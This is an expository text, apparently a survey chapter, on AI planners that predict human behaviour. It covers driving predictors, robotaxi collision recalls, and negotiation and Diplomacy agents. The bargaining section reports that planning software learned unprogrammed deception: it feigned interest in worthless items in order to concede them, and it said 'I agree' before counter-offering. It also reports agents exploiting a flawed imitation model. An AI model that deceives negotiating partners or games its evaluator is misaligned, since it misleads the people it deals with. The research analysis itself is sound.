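The example assumes that turning has no effect on the driver, which is too strict. Perhaps half of the drivers who had not meant to yield would brake for a car already in their path. The interventional probability then rises to 75% and the expected score to −2.5. Waiting is still the better choice, because turning beats it only when the probability is above 84%.

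More recordings of the same kind would not correct the error. The same table would result if human drivers decided without looking, turned half the time, and by turning raised the chance that the other driver yielded from 10% to 90%. In that case, the automated car really would meet a yielding driver 90% of the time when it turned. To tell the two explanations apart, a designer needs to know what the human drivers were responding to.

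If the recordings also show whether the oncoming car was slowing before the turn, the designer can separate the two cases and weight each by how common it is:

P(yield | do(turn)) = P(yield | turn, slowing) × 0.5 + P(yield | turn, not slowing) × 0.5 = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

If the car detects that an oncoming driver is slowing and uses this in its prediction, it avoids the error, because the conditional and interventional predictions are the same for drivers who are slowing. The error remains when human drivers responded to a cue missing from the predictor's input, such as a nod or a wave.

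### When the plan gives away the answer

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) show in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that the error arises even without a hidden nod, when a predictor receives the car's whole planned path at once. They criticise conditional behaviour prediction, which forecasts other drivers' paths from a complete future path for the car, as in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*. In recordings, if a car is crossing the junction at speed three seconds into its path, this is usually because the oncoming driver has already slowed down. The end of the path is therefore evidence of the driver's earlier response. A predictor that has learned this pattern forecasts the behaviour of a driver who knows the plan in advance, but a real driver can respond only to what the car has done so far.

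Tang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two simulated cars approaching a point where their paths cross. Each was 15 metres away, with the human driver travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. The human driver was due to arrive first, so the robot car would normally have yielded, but it accelerated hard to 10 metres per second. The conditional prediction was that the human driver would always yield and the cars would never collide. When the robot car carried out the manoeuvre in simulation, the human driver sometimes did not yield and at other times began braking much later than predicted.

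They then used real recordings from the nuScenes dataset to look for the same leak in Trajectron++, a learned predictor much smaller than a foundation model. They split the car's next six seconds into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast of what other road users did in the first two seconds. The last four seconds should have contributed nothing, since other road users had not seen them yet, but each of the two later parts contributed about a third as much as the first. After they closed the input channel responsible, the later parts contributed almost nothing.

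The faulty version would have won an ordinary accuracy test. It improved the score for the probabilities assigned to what happened by 13.4% over a predictor that did not receive the car's path, while the repaired version improved it by only 4.8%. The faulty version scores higher because the recorded car was reacting to other drivers, so its later movements contain information about them. That information is missing when a planner proposes a path that nobody has driven.

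Tang and colleagues did not test either version in control of a car. They expect the bias to show only in highly interactive scenes, which are a small share of traffic. Closing the leak is necessary but not sufficient, because a planner may propose paths unlike any in the recordings, and even a repaired predictor can be wrong about those.

### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

The same confusion can build up in a model that generates its own actions one after another. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses sequence models, which predict each item in a series from the items before it. Language models and several recent driving models work this way.

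The main example from Ortega and colleagues has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from recordings of the expert. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. In the recordings, the chosen box always held the prize, so the model predicts the prize with certainty whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is one half. They call this error a self-delusion.

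At the left turn, the oncoming driver's intention takes the place of the hidden prize. Suppose the car has begun to turn and then gets a glimpse of the oncoming car that is three times as likely if the driver is not yielding. The correct calculation starts from even odds and uses only the glimpse:

P(yield | do(turn), glimpse) = 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

A model that treats the car's own turn as if a well-informed human had chosen it also multiplies the odds of yielding by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds become 9 to 3, a probability of 75%. The model now predicts that the driver will probably yield despite the warning sign, because it counts the car's own decision to turn as evidence.

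Ortega and colleagues show that the delusion disappears if the model treats its own past actions as interventions and learns only from their effects. This requires knowing the causal structure, because if opening a box had put the prize inside it, the model's certainty would have been justified. They also note that the problem shrinks when observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden factor. A car with good sensors will often detect an oncoming driver braking, but it may have to commit to a turn before the driver does anything observable.

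### Structured and black-box models of drivers

If recordings do not show how people respond to an action, a predictor needs either new data or built-in assumptions. Swamy and colleagues compared these two approaches in a simulated merging task. Their black-box predictor was the cloned driver, and their structured predictor was the rational-choice model, which they call a theory of mind. This model describes the driver's reward using a few weighted features, such as staying away from other cars, keeping in lane and making progress, and learns the weights from data.

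With the structured model, the robot car merged ahead of the driver before it had any data on how the two cars interacted. A driver who wants to avoid other cars will slow for one that moves in front, and the model could predict this reaction even for a manoeuvre that wasn't in its data. The black-box predictor failed to predict it.

The black-box predictor caught up when Swamy and colleagues gave it data from a car that already drove in the best way for that driver, but it still needed about ten times as much data. Nobody has such recordings before working out how the car should drive, though recordings of people merging in front of one another may sometimes work instead.

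Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways that broke the structured model's assumptions, such as by giving it blind spots, a tendency to panic, or a habit of planning only one step ahead. The planner with the structured model did better at first in all the comparisons they plotted, and the black-box predictor usually caught up but did not overtake it. The structured model's success was partly luck, because several of the changes made the driver slower, so a car whose model predicted that the driver would make room could merge even more easily. With the aggressive driver described earlier, the model's error happened to offset the planner's short horizon.

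Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the task also favoured the structured model. They generally expect black-box predictors to do better eventually, given enough of the right data. Their structured model had its own flaw, because it assumed that the driver knows the robot car's plan. They call this a very strong assumption, equivalent to reading the robot's mind. Tang and colleagues found the same mistake in predictors trained on recordings. At a left turn, it would lead a model to predict that the oncoming driver brakes before the robot car has moved.

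### Joint prediction and planning in current driving models

Large driving models increasingly learn to predict other road users and to drive with the same network. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a family of such models at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. The models learned from about 450,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They generate the movements of eight road users together, one small time step after another:

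p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = Πₜ Πₘ p(aₜᵐ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

Here S is the scene, aₜᵐ is the movement of road user *m* at step *t*, and Aₜ is everyone's movements at that step. Each movement depends only on what has already happened. If a planner fixes its own car's movements and lets the model generate the rest, later parts of the plan cannot influence earlier parts of the forecast. This prevents the leak that Tang and colleagues found, and they had suggested intervening on a joint model in this way. It does not correct for cues that human drivers saw and the model did not.

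A joint model does not by itself determine how a car should drive, and *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that work on joint prediction often leaves open how to get a robust driving policy from it. Baniodeh and colleagues trained their models further to generate only the automated car's own path along a given route. At each step the model samples 128 possible paths, and a selection rule picks one, favouring paths that are close to the others on average and that make more progress. The car follows that path for a tenth of a second before the process repeats.

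In this procedure, an oncoming driver's response is only implicit in the paths, because a path that goes straight through the junction resembles recordings in which the other driver gave way. A large bonus for progress could therefore favour futures in which other drivers give way. Baniodeh and colleagues limit this by adjusting the bonus until all the models are about equally assertive, measured against human driving, and frequent replanning lets the car change its plan.

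They also ran a *closed-loop* test, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. Failures fell steadily, along with prediction error, as the models grew and trained for longer. This is some evidence that prediction accuracy is a guide to driving performance, at least when only the scale of the model changes. But some of the other cars in the simulation replayed recordings, so an oncoming driver who had slowed in the recording would slow again whatever the automated car did. The rest were simulated drivers that had learned by imitation, and they could have exaggerated the automated car's influence in the same way. The drop in failures is therefore not evidence that joint training removes the error.

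Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar combination in the Waymo Foundation Model. One component, the World Decoder, predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's own paths, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows the same component producing driving actions and predictions of other road users together. Waymo also adapts the foundation model into a simulator, in which the driving software learns by reinforcement, and a critic, which grades the driving. It has since introduced a generative simulator, the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026). If a simulator made the same mistakes as the driving software about how people react, it would reward the software for acting on them.

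Waymo has data on how others react to its cars when they drive themselves, which recordings of human drivers cannot supply. Its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, and Waymo argues that no amount of simulation or manual driving can reproduce these reactions. The data also reduce the problem of hidden cues, because software chose each action from inputs the company can record. They still provide little information about manoeuvres the cars never attempt.

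Two papers from November 2026 address the gap in recordings directly. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines models that generate video of what would happen if the car took a given action. Recorded drives mostly end safely, so a model trained on them may make dangerous actions look safe. In a real-world test with a pedestrian dummy crossing the road, the researchers used an existing model, Vista, to generate video of the car continuing ahead. The dummy stayed at about the same distance throughout the video, so continuing looked harmless. The paper's corrected model showed the car approaching the dummy, and the planner's score for continuing changed accordingly. The test shows the optimistic error and a way to reduce it, but a dummy does not react to the car, so the test leaves out the car's influence on other drivers, which a left turn depends on.

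*TrajWAM* (Fang, Kezierbieke et al., 2026) trains a planner based on a three-billion-parameter foundation model to forecast the scene as well as drive. The recording supplies the correct forecast for the path the car actually took. An altered path has no recorded outcome, so training only pushes its forecast to differ from the original one. This makes the forecast depend on the car's plan without teaching the model how an oncoming driver would respond to that plan.

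Fang and colleagues tested the planner in closed loop on 220 simulated routes. A version trained further on planning alone completed 157 successfully. Adding forecasts that ignored the car's path raised the number to 161, making the forecasts depend on the path raised it to 164, and adding the push for different forecasts raised it to 166. On a smaller set of routes with repeated training, the gains in overall driving score held up, but the gains in successful routes could have been due to chance. In emergency braking, the planner succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSight, a related model whose forecasts do not depend on the car's path. The planner skips the forecasts when it drives and outputs its path directly, so these results cannot show whether it predicts other drivers' reactions correctly.

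## Road collisions in which a driverless car expected the wrong move

Wrong predictions have also led to collisions on public roads. The companies involved have explained three such collisions in some detail, all minor and without injuries. In Mountain View in 2016, the software in a Google car wrongly predicted what a bus driver would choose to do. In 2023, the software in other driverless cars wrongly predicted how a jointed bus would move in San Francisco and how a towed pickup would move in Phoenix.

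### A bus driver who did not give way

On 14 February 2016, a Lexus driven by Google's software, with a test driver on board, was heading east on El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. It was about to turn right from a lane wide enough for two lines of traffic. Waymo was then Google's self-driving car project, and according to its *Scenes from the streets* (2016), Google had begun several weeks earlier to have its cars keep to the right-hand edge of such lanes before turning, as human drivers do to let others pass on the left. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked the edge of the lane, so the car had to stop and then move back towards the centre.

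The software detected a bus approaching from behind and predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The car pulled out at about 2 mph and hit the side of the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph. According to Google's accident report to California's motor vehicle department, quoted in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016), the test driver had seen the bus in the mirror about three seconds before the contact and had also believed that it would slow or stop. KQED reported that the car had to be towed and that the damage to the bus was mostly cosmetic.

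The software predicted that the bus driver would slow down, but the bus driver carried on. Google supposed that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. The test driver was there to catch the software's mistakes but missed this one because they had also expected the bus to slow down.

The car's new practice of keeping to the edge of its lane may have contributed. A car that stays in the middle rarely has to pull out from the kerb in front of a bus, so the software may have had little data on how bus drivers respond. If so, the change in the car's own behaviour caused a distribution shift, but Google did not report what data its predictions relied on.

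Google replayed the incident and thousands of variations of it in simulation, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. In the planning rule, this lowers p(h | s, a) where h is a large vehicle's driver yielding. As in the earlier merging example, a small reduction can change the car's decision. The drawback is that the car will now sometimes wait for a bus whose driver would have let it in.

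### A bus whose front half was out of view

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. Claims Journal (2023) places the collision on Haight Street, citing Cruise's report to California.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes how one of its driverless cars hit an articulated bus that had pulled out of a stop in front of it. The car at first detected both sections of the bus, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the car's view of the front. The software kept estimating the front section's motion and predicted that the rear would follow it. When the bus slowed down, the software still estimated that the hidden front section was moving forward, so it predicted that the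 rear section would keep moving too, and the car braked too late. *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, a blog post by Cruise's chief executive, gives the speed of the collision as about 10 mph.

The rear section of the bus was in view the whole time, but the car braked late because its software relied on a prediction about the part that was out of view. The software modelled the bus as able to bend, which would normally be an advantage. The car might have braked sooner with a cruder model that treated the back of the bus as a solid box. A software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the collision, had introduced the feature responsible.

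Cruise judged the bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable, so the difficulty was not in guessing the driver's intentions. The error also required an unusual combination of circumstances. Both sections of the bus had to be visible at first, the front section then had to disappear from view, and the bus had to slow down within a few seconds. Cruise found no other collision with this cause in more than a million miles of driverless travel. It installed new software on all its cars by 25 March, two days after the collision. On 3 April it filed a recall of 300 vehicles with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

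### Two cars and the same towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck drove straight ahead in a shared centre turn lane, while the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to the right. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car came up from behind in that travel lane and struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers. The filing gives no exact speeds but describes the cars and the pickup as moving in the same direction at "low relative speeds".

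A towed vehicle normally trails behind the vehicle pulling it. The wheels on this pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so it kept travelling at an angle. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to this "persistent orientation mismatch", which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo has not published the predicted path, but the software may have predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the tow truck and leave the lane clear.

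The second collision shows that cars sharing a predictor can repeat the same mistake, because whatever misleads the first is likely to mislead the second. If the two cars' errors had been independent, and each car had a 1-in-1,000 chance of misjudging the pickup, the chance of both doing so would have been one in a million. Shared software also allows one repair to be applied to every car. Between 20 December and 12 January, Waymo updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles, including those that had never encountered a badly towed pickup.

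The posted filing for the formal recall is dated 16 February 2024, although NHTSA (2024) dates Waymo's report to 13 February. Companies normally issue a recall to tell owners that their car needs a repair, but Waymo owned every affected car and had already updated them all, so it issued this one to inform the public.

There is no evidence that a foundation model made any of these three predictions. The 2016 collision predates such models, and neither Cruise nor Waymo said what kind of model was behind its 2023 error. Only the Mountain View collision clearly involved a failure to predict human behaviour. In San Francisco and Phoenix, the software misjudged how one part of a vehicle follows another, and better predictions of drivers' intentions would probably not have prevented either collision. Both are still relevant to planning around people, because each car acted on a wrong forecast of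 a vehicle's movement while its sensors had that vehicle in view.

### Later recalls that name a prediction

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas after wrongly predicting what the driver would do. No one was injured. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes how this can happen. A car edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi's software makes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into the lane, and plans its path accordingly. If the car stops instead, the robotaxi may be unable to avoid it.

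Zoox's software predicted that a driver would keep going, but the driver stopped. This was the reverse of the error in Mountain View, where Google's software wrongly predicted that a driver would give way.

How confident a prediction is matters as much as which move it predicts. If the planner assigns a 30% chance to the other driver stopping, there is good reason to choose a path that works whether or not the driver stops, like the car that edges forward before a left turn. At a 1% chance, such a path seems hardly worth the delay.

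Zoox found that the problem arose only at speeds above 40 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 45 mph needs more than three times the distance it needs at 25 mph, which leaves less room to recover from a wrong forecast. Zoox first paused all its driverless cars, then allowed them back into areas with lower speeds. It released new software on 16 and 17 April, and the recall covered 270 vehicles.

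Many robotaxi recalls do not involve predictions of human behaviour. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Two more recalls in November covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes and cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Neither account attributes the problem to a wrong prediction of what another road user would do.

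Regulators can also check whether a repair has held. Waymo reported that by 17 November 2025 it had updated all the cars affected by a fault that let them pass stopped school buses. Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to assess the repair and find the cause of the later incidents. Nothing published so far shows that the fault was a prediction error. Still, the case shows that a company's own tests may not settle whether a fault will recur. Cruise relied on such tests when it concluded that its bus error would not recur.

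### How people adapt to driverless cars

A predictor that is accurate when a company launches its cars may become less accurate as people learn how the cars behave. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse this, treating a pedestrian and a driver who want the same stretch of road as players in a game of chicken, where each would like the other to stop. Pedestrians usually wait because a human driver might be distracted, drunk or unwilling to brake. If they know that a driverless car will always stop, they can step out whenever they like.

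A small calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Let *q* be the chance that the car fails to stop, *b* the benefit of crossing at once and *c* the cost of being hit. Crossing at once is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × b > q × c, which is the same as q < b / (b + c)

If crossing at once is worth 1 and being hit is worth −9,999, a pedestrian should step out only when *q*, the chance that the vehicle fails to stop, is below 1 in 10,000. The pedestrian should therefore wait for a driver who fails to stop once in 1,000 times, but step out in front of a car that fails once in 100,000 times. On this argument, making the car safer encourages people to step out in front of it.

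Recordings from before that change would show people waiting, so a predictor trained on them would underestimate how often people step out. Training on newer recordings would correct the forecast but might reinforce the habit, because the car would predict that more people will step out, slow down more often, and give people further reason to believe it will stop. Drivers could also learn to cut in ahead of a cautious car. Millard-Ball expects this disadvantage to slow driverless cars in cities, perhaps enough to hold back their adoption, while making streets more convenient for pedestrians.

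Millard-Ball assumes that people know the car will stop and care mainly about time and injury. Courtesy, habit and traffic law may also restrain them. *Ghost Driver* (2016), an early field study, found little sign of people taking advantage of the car. Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and observed 67 people meeting the apparently empty car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, yet dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. But these people were meeting such a car for the first time, and Millard-Ball's argument concerns what they would do after many safe encounters. Testing it would require observing the same streets before and after driverless cars became common.

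A company can respond by making its cars more assertive, which gives people a reason to be careful again. The transition may be risky, because a software update can change a whole fleet's behaviour within days, while people still expect the cars to act as before. If drivers are used to robotaxis waiting at the kerb, more of them will assume that one will stay put, as Google thought the bus driver had in 2016, and they will be surprised when it pulls out.

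Regulators now consider assertiveness a possible defect in driverless cars. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi company operating in Dallas and Austin, after its cars had 16 crashes, one of which led to an alleged minor injury. A human operator was in the driver's seat in every crash. Videos show the cars changing lanes into the path of vehicles beside them, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and striking stationary objects. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), this behaviour may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness" as well as insufficient competence.

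Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which covers 223 vehicles, attributes the lane-change problem to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres carried out "with high confidence". It does not name a wrong prediction of another driver as the cause. The software might have predicted that drivers would make room, failed to detect them, or given too little weight to the risk. Avride's repair restricted the planner, limiting sideways manoeuvres and blocking lane changes when the software identifies a possible conflict. That can prevent some collisions even if the predictor is unchanged. The crashes are weak evidence about human adaptation because hitting a stationary object does not involve misjudging anyone's expectations.

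### What collision reports leave out

Most wrong predictions probably do no harm, because somebody brakes or the car changes its plan in time. Suppose a fleet wrongly predicts in 1,000 merges that the other driver will make room. If late braking prevents a collision in 99.9% of those cases, there is one collision, and the other 999 errors do not appear in crash reports. If late braking works in only 99.8% of cases, collisions double even though the predictions are no worse. The number of collisions is therefore a poor measure of how often the software misjudges people.

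Many events that stop short of a crash also go unreported. In an earlier investigation of Waymo, NHTSA examined 22 incidents, of which 17 were crashes that the company had to report and five came from public sources. A car that waits too long because it wrongly predicts that nobody will let it in is even less likely to be recorded, so crash reports make it seem that predictors err mainly in the dangerous direction.

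After a crash, the public depends largely on the company to explain the cause. After the Mountain View collision, a critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016) called for the release of all technical data and video from every such crash. Public crash narratives can still omit basic details. In February 2026, another bus and a Waymo car preparing to turn right collided in Mountain View, and the copy of the narrative in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14199* has placeholders in place of the day and street names.

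Some crashes may involve no misprediction. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company reported minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) is investigating. The car may have had little chance to predict the movement of a child it could not see, although a planner can still slow down near a school in case a hidden child appears.

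The filings also don't show whether the planner tended to select actions that the predictor had wrongly scored well. To establish this kind of predictor exploitation, an investigator would need the other actions the planner considered, their predicted scores, and some estimate of what would have happened under each. The Google car may have pulled out because an error made that option look better than waiting, or because its software predicted that buses would yield in every such case, and the published account is consistent with either explanation.

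Waymo, which runs the largest fleet, says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats in reporting the November recalls. This comparison covers crashes of every cause, so it is evidence of how safe the cars are overall, but it doesn't show how often they misjudge a person's next move. Good sensors, cautious planning and quick braking can all keep the crash rate low even when the predictor is wrong.

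## Bargaining and Diplomacy: planning against imitations of human negotiators

In negotiation experiments, researchers can compare an action's predicted result with its real one, because every conversation ends in a score and they can run the same software first with a simulated partner and then with people. Public crash reports rarely include this comparison.

### Splitting books, hats and balls

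In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built software that bargains in written English. Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to agree on who gets what. The items are worth a total of 10 points to each player, but neither player can see how much each item is worth to the other. If a hat is worth 4 points to one player and nothing to the other, both can gain from a good split. If they don't reach a deal, both score 0.

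The human predictor was a set of small recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, rather than a foundation model. It learned by behaviour cloning from 5,808 conversations between pairs of online workers. It predicted both players' words, so it could negotiate or simulate a person for another negotiator. As a negotiator, it wrote fluently but gave in too easily.

One way to make it bargain harder was to plan with *rollouts*, which are simulated continuations of the conversation. Before each message, the software drafted 10 possible replies. For each reply, the model wrote the rest of the conversation five times, playing both sides until they reached a deal. The software then scored each reply *u*:

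R(u) = average over the five rollouts of r(o) × p(o | conversation)

Here *o* is the final split, r(o) is the number of points it gives the software, and p(o | conversation) is the model's probability for that split given the finished conversation. The probability matters because both players score 0 if they report different splits. The software sent the reply with the highest score. This is the planning rule from the first section, with a small sample in place of the full sum. With only five rollouts per reply, luck could affect which reply scored highest.

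The other way was reinforcement learning, in which the negotiator held 4,086 practice conversations with a copy of the imitation model and training strengthened the wording that led to high scores. When Lewis and colleagues let both sides learn, the programs' messages drifted away from human language. The score depends only on the final split, so two programs that learn together can score well with any wording that works between them, even if a person would not understand it.

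Lewis and colleagues therefore kept the partner fixed. They also trained the negotiator to imitate the human conversations for one round after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The trained negotiator still predicted human messages slightly worse than the original model, though this may partly reflect different choices about what to ask for.

They tested four negotiators against the imitation model and against online workers, who believed they were talking to another person. Scores are out of 10, and a failed negotiation scores 0.

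| Negotiator | Score with the imitation model | Deals reached | Score with people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both methods | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Using both methods raised the negotiator's score with the simulated partner by almost 3 points but did not raise its score with people. Most of the shortfall came from people who refused to make a deal. When people did agree, the negotiator averaged 8.0 points, not far below the 8.8 it got with the simulated partner. Rollouts alone modestly raised the score with people.

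Lewis and colleagues report that the negotiator with both methods outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2. But the people who faced the plain imitation model had averaged 5.8, so the harder bargaining lowered people's scores without raising the software's.

The planning negotiators tended to repeat the same demand in new words. This tactic worked better on the imitation model than on people, who would often rather score nothing than give in to a stubborn partner. The result is a clear case of predictor exploitation with real people. Distribution shift probably contributed, since the recorded conversations may have contained few partners this stubborn.

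The negotiator with both methods also often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this happened because messages that began this way usually came at the end of the recorded negotiations, and the other player rarely went on haggling. People wrote "I agree" because they had reached a deal, but the software used the phrase as if it would produce one. The same confusion between conditional and interventional prediction can make a car turn across traffic.

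Planning also produced deception that nobody had programmed. The software sometimes sent messages that falsely signalled interest in an item worthless to it, then gave it up as a concession. The imitation model gave such messages a low probability because the people in the recordings were generally honest, but the planner used rollouts to select messages by expected points, regardless of how unusual they were.

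*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) later applied self-play to foundation models in the same game. It had language models negotiate with copies of themselves and fine-tuned them on the more successful conversations. Scores rose to between 14 and 17 times the original level in self-play, and to between 2.5 and 6 times with people, so much of the improvement did not carry over. Gains this large are possible only from a very low starting score, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to complete a valid deal at all.

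### An agent that only its copies understand

In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. No promise is binding. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the supporting order matches the attack exactly, so allies have to agree on details. Researchers also study a version without messages, in which players can communicate only through their moves.

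Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA for this silent version by self-play, without any human games. DORA and the other silent-version agents described below were neural networks built for the game, not foundation models. In a two-player variant, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after an adjustment for luck.

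The full game went differently. A player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of all players' squares, so seven equal players would average 14.3%. One agent trained on human games averaged 1.1% against six copies of DORA, while one DORA averaged 11.0% against six copies of that agent. DORA did badly even against copies of a second DORA trained from different random starting values, scoring 7.5% in one pairing and 3.2% in the other.

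As in the cooking game, self-play does not prepare an agent for partners who cooperate differently from its copies. When two allies plan to attack a neighbour, either one can attack while the other supports, as long as both expect the same arrangement. In self-play, the agent and its copies settle on one arrangement. A partner with other habits may expect the other one, so both allies could end up supporting while neither attacks.

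Those seven-player tests used programs that imitated people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, later entered DORA in a tournament with 62 people, where each game had one agent and six people. DORA had an average score of 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games.

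### Planning that stays close to human play

A planner could instead learn the best response to an imitation of human players, but that approach had already gone wrong in the bargaining software. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a compromise that rewards good moves and penalises departures from human play.

Let τ(a) be the probability that the imitation model gives to move *a*, Q(a) the move's estimated value, and π(a) the probability that the planner will choose it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the planner departs from the imitation model:

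KL(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

It is 0 when the two agree on every move, and it grows as the planner favours moves that people seldom make. The planner picks the probabilities π that maximise

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ)

The number λ sets the price of departing from human play. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero, once a constant μ is included to make the probabilities sum to 1:

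Q(a) − λ ln[π(a) / τ(a)] − λ − μ = 0

Rearranging gives

ln π(a) = ln τ(a) + Q(a)/λ − (1 + μ/λ)

The final bracket is the same for every move, so it only rescales the probabilities, and

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

If people chose every move equally often, τ would cancel, leaving the noisy-rational model from the first section with θ = 1/λ. In *Diplomacy*, the value of a move depends on what the other players do, so Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL, repeats the calculation for every player until their predicted choices settle.

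Take an invented turn with three possible moves. The last two columns give the planner's probabilities at a large and a small λ.

| Move | Imitation model, τ | Estimated value, Q | λ = 2 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support an ally | 70% | 4 | 77.5% | 0.3% |
| Hold position | 29% | 3 | 19.5% | under 0.1% |
| Surprise attack | 1% | 6 | 3.0% | 99.7% |

At λ = 2, supporting an ally has a weight of 0.70 × exp(4/2) = 5.17, holding has 0.29 × exp(3/2) = 1.30 and attacking has 0.01 × exp(6/2) = 0.20. Dividing each weight by their sum, 6.67, gives the probabilities. At λ = 0.2, the differences between the exponents are ten times as large, and attacking becomes the most likely action.

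Suppose the attack's true value is 1, and it looks good only because the predictor wrongly expects the neighbour to leave a border undefended. The planner with the small λ then earns about 1.0 on average, and the one with the large λ earns about 3.7. If the estimate of 6 is right, they earn about 6.0 and 3.9 respectively.

The anchor penalizes unusual moves. In this example people support an ally 70 times as often as they attack, so the attack has to look better by λ ln 70 points before the planner is equally likely to choose it. That is 8.5 points at λ = 2 and 0.85 at λ = 0.2. An error in the predictor has to exceed this penalty to change the planner's preference, which is useful because the predictor has the least data on rare moves. But the penalty applies equally to a rare move that really is better, and a strongly anchored planner also copies common human mistakes. The anchor gives little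 protection when the predictor is wrong about how people respond to an ordinary move.

In the silent version of *Diplomacy*, Jacob and colleagues found that a light anchor (small λ) made their planner both stronger against imitations of people and better at predicting human moves than it was with no anchor. At a larger λ, the planner predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. Anchored search also predicted human moves in chess and Go better than imitation alone, probably because people plan ahead too.

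The 2022 tournament tested these approaches in games with people. The two versions of Diplodocus, an agent that used the anchor during self-play, had average scores of 27% and 26%, while a best response to the imitation model averaged 23%. The standard errors were about 4 points, so these games alone do not clearly show which method is better. The gap was wider in games with a mix of other programs, where the Diplodocus versions scored 28–29% and the best response scored 18%, with standard errors of 1 point. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that the imitation model blunders more than people do, and that a best response to it learns to rely on those blunders.

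### Cicero: predicting moves from conversation

Meta's Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, including the messages between players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it combined the anchored planner with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text and then on human games. This was a foundation model, though a small one by current standards.

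To predict another player's move, Cicero started with an imitation model's prediction, based on the board and their conversation. The piKL calculation then shifted that prediction towards moves that would benefit the player. Bakhtin and colleagues did not rely on imitation alone because it can pick up misleading correlations between what people say and what they do. The calculation also let Cicero account for lies without a lie detector. A promise to retreat raised the imitation model's estimate that the player would retreat, but if the player would gain by breaking the promise, the calculation moved the final prediction back towards an attack.

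For its own move, Cicero chose the one with the highest

Q(a) + λ ln τ(a)

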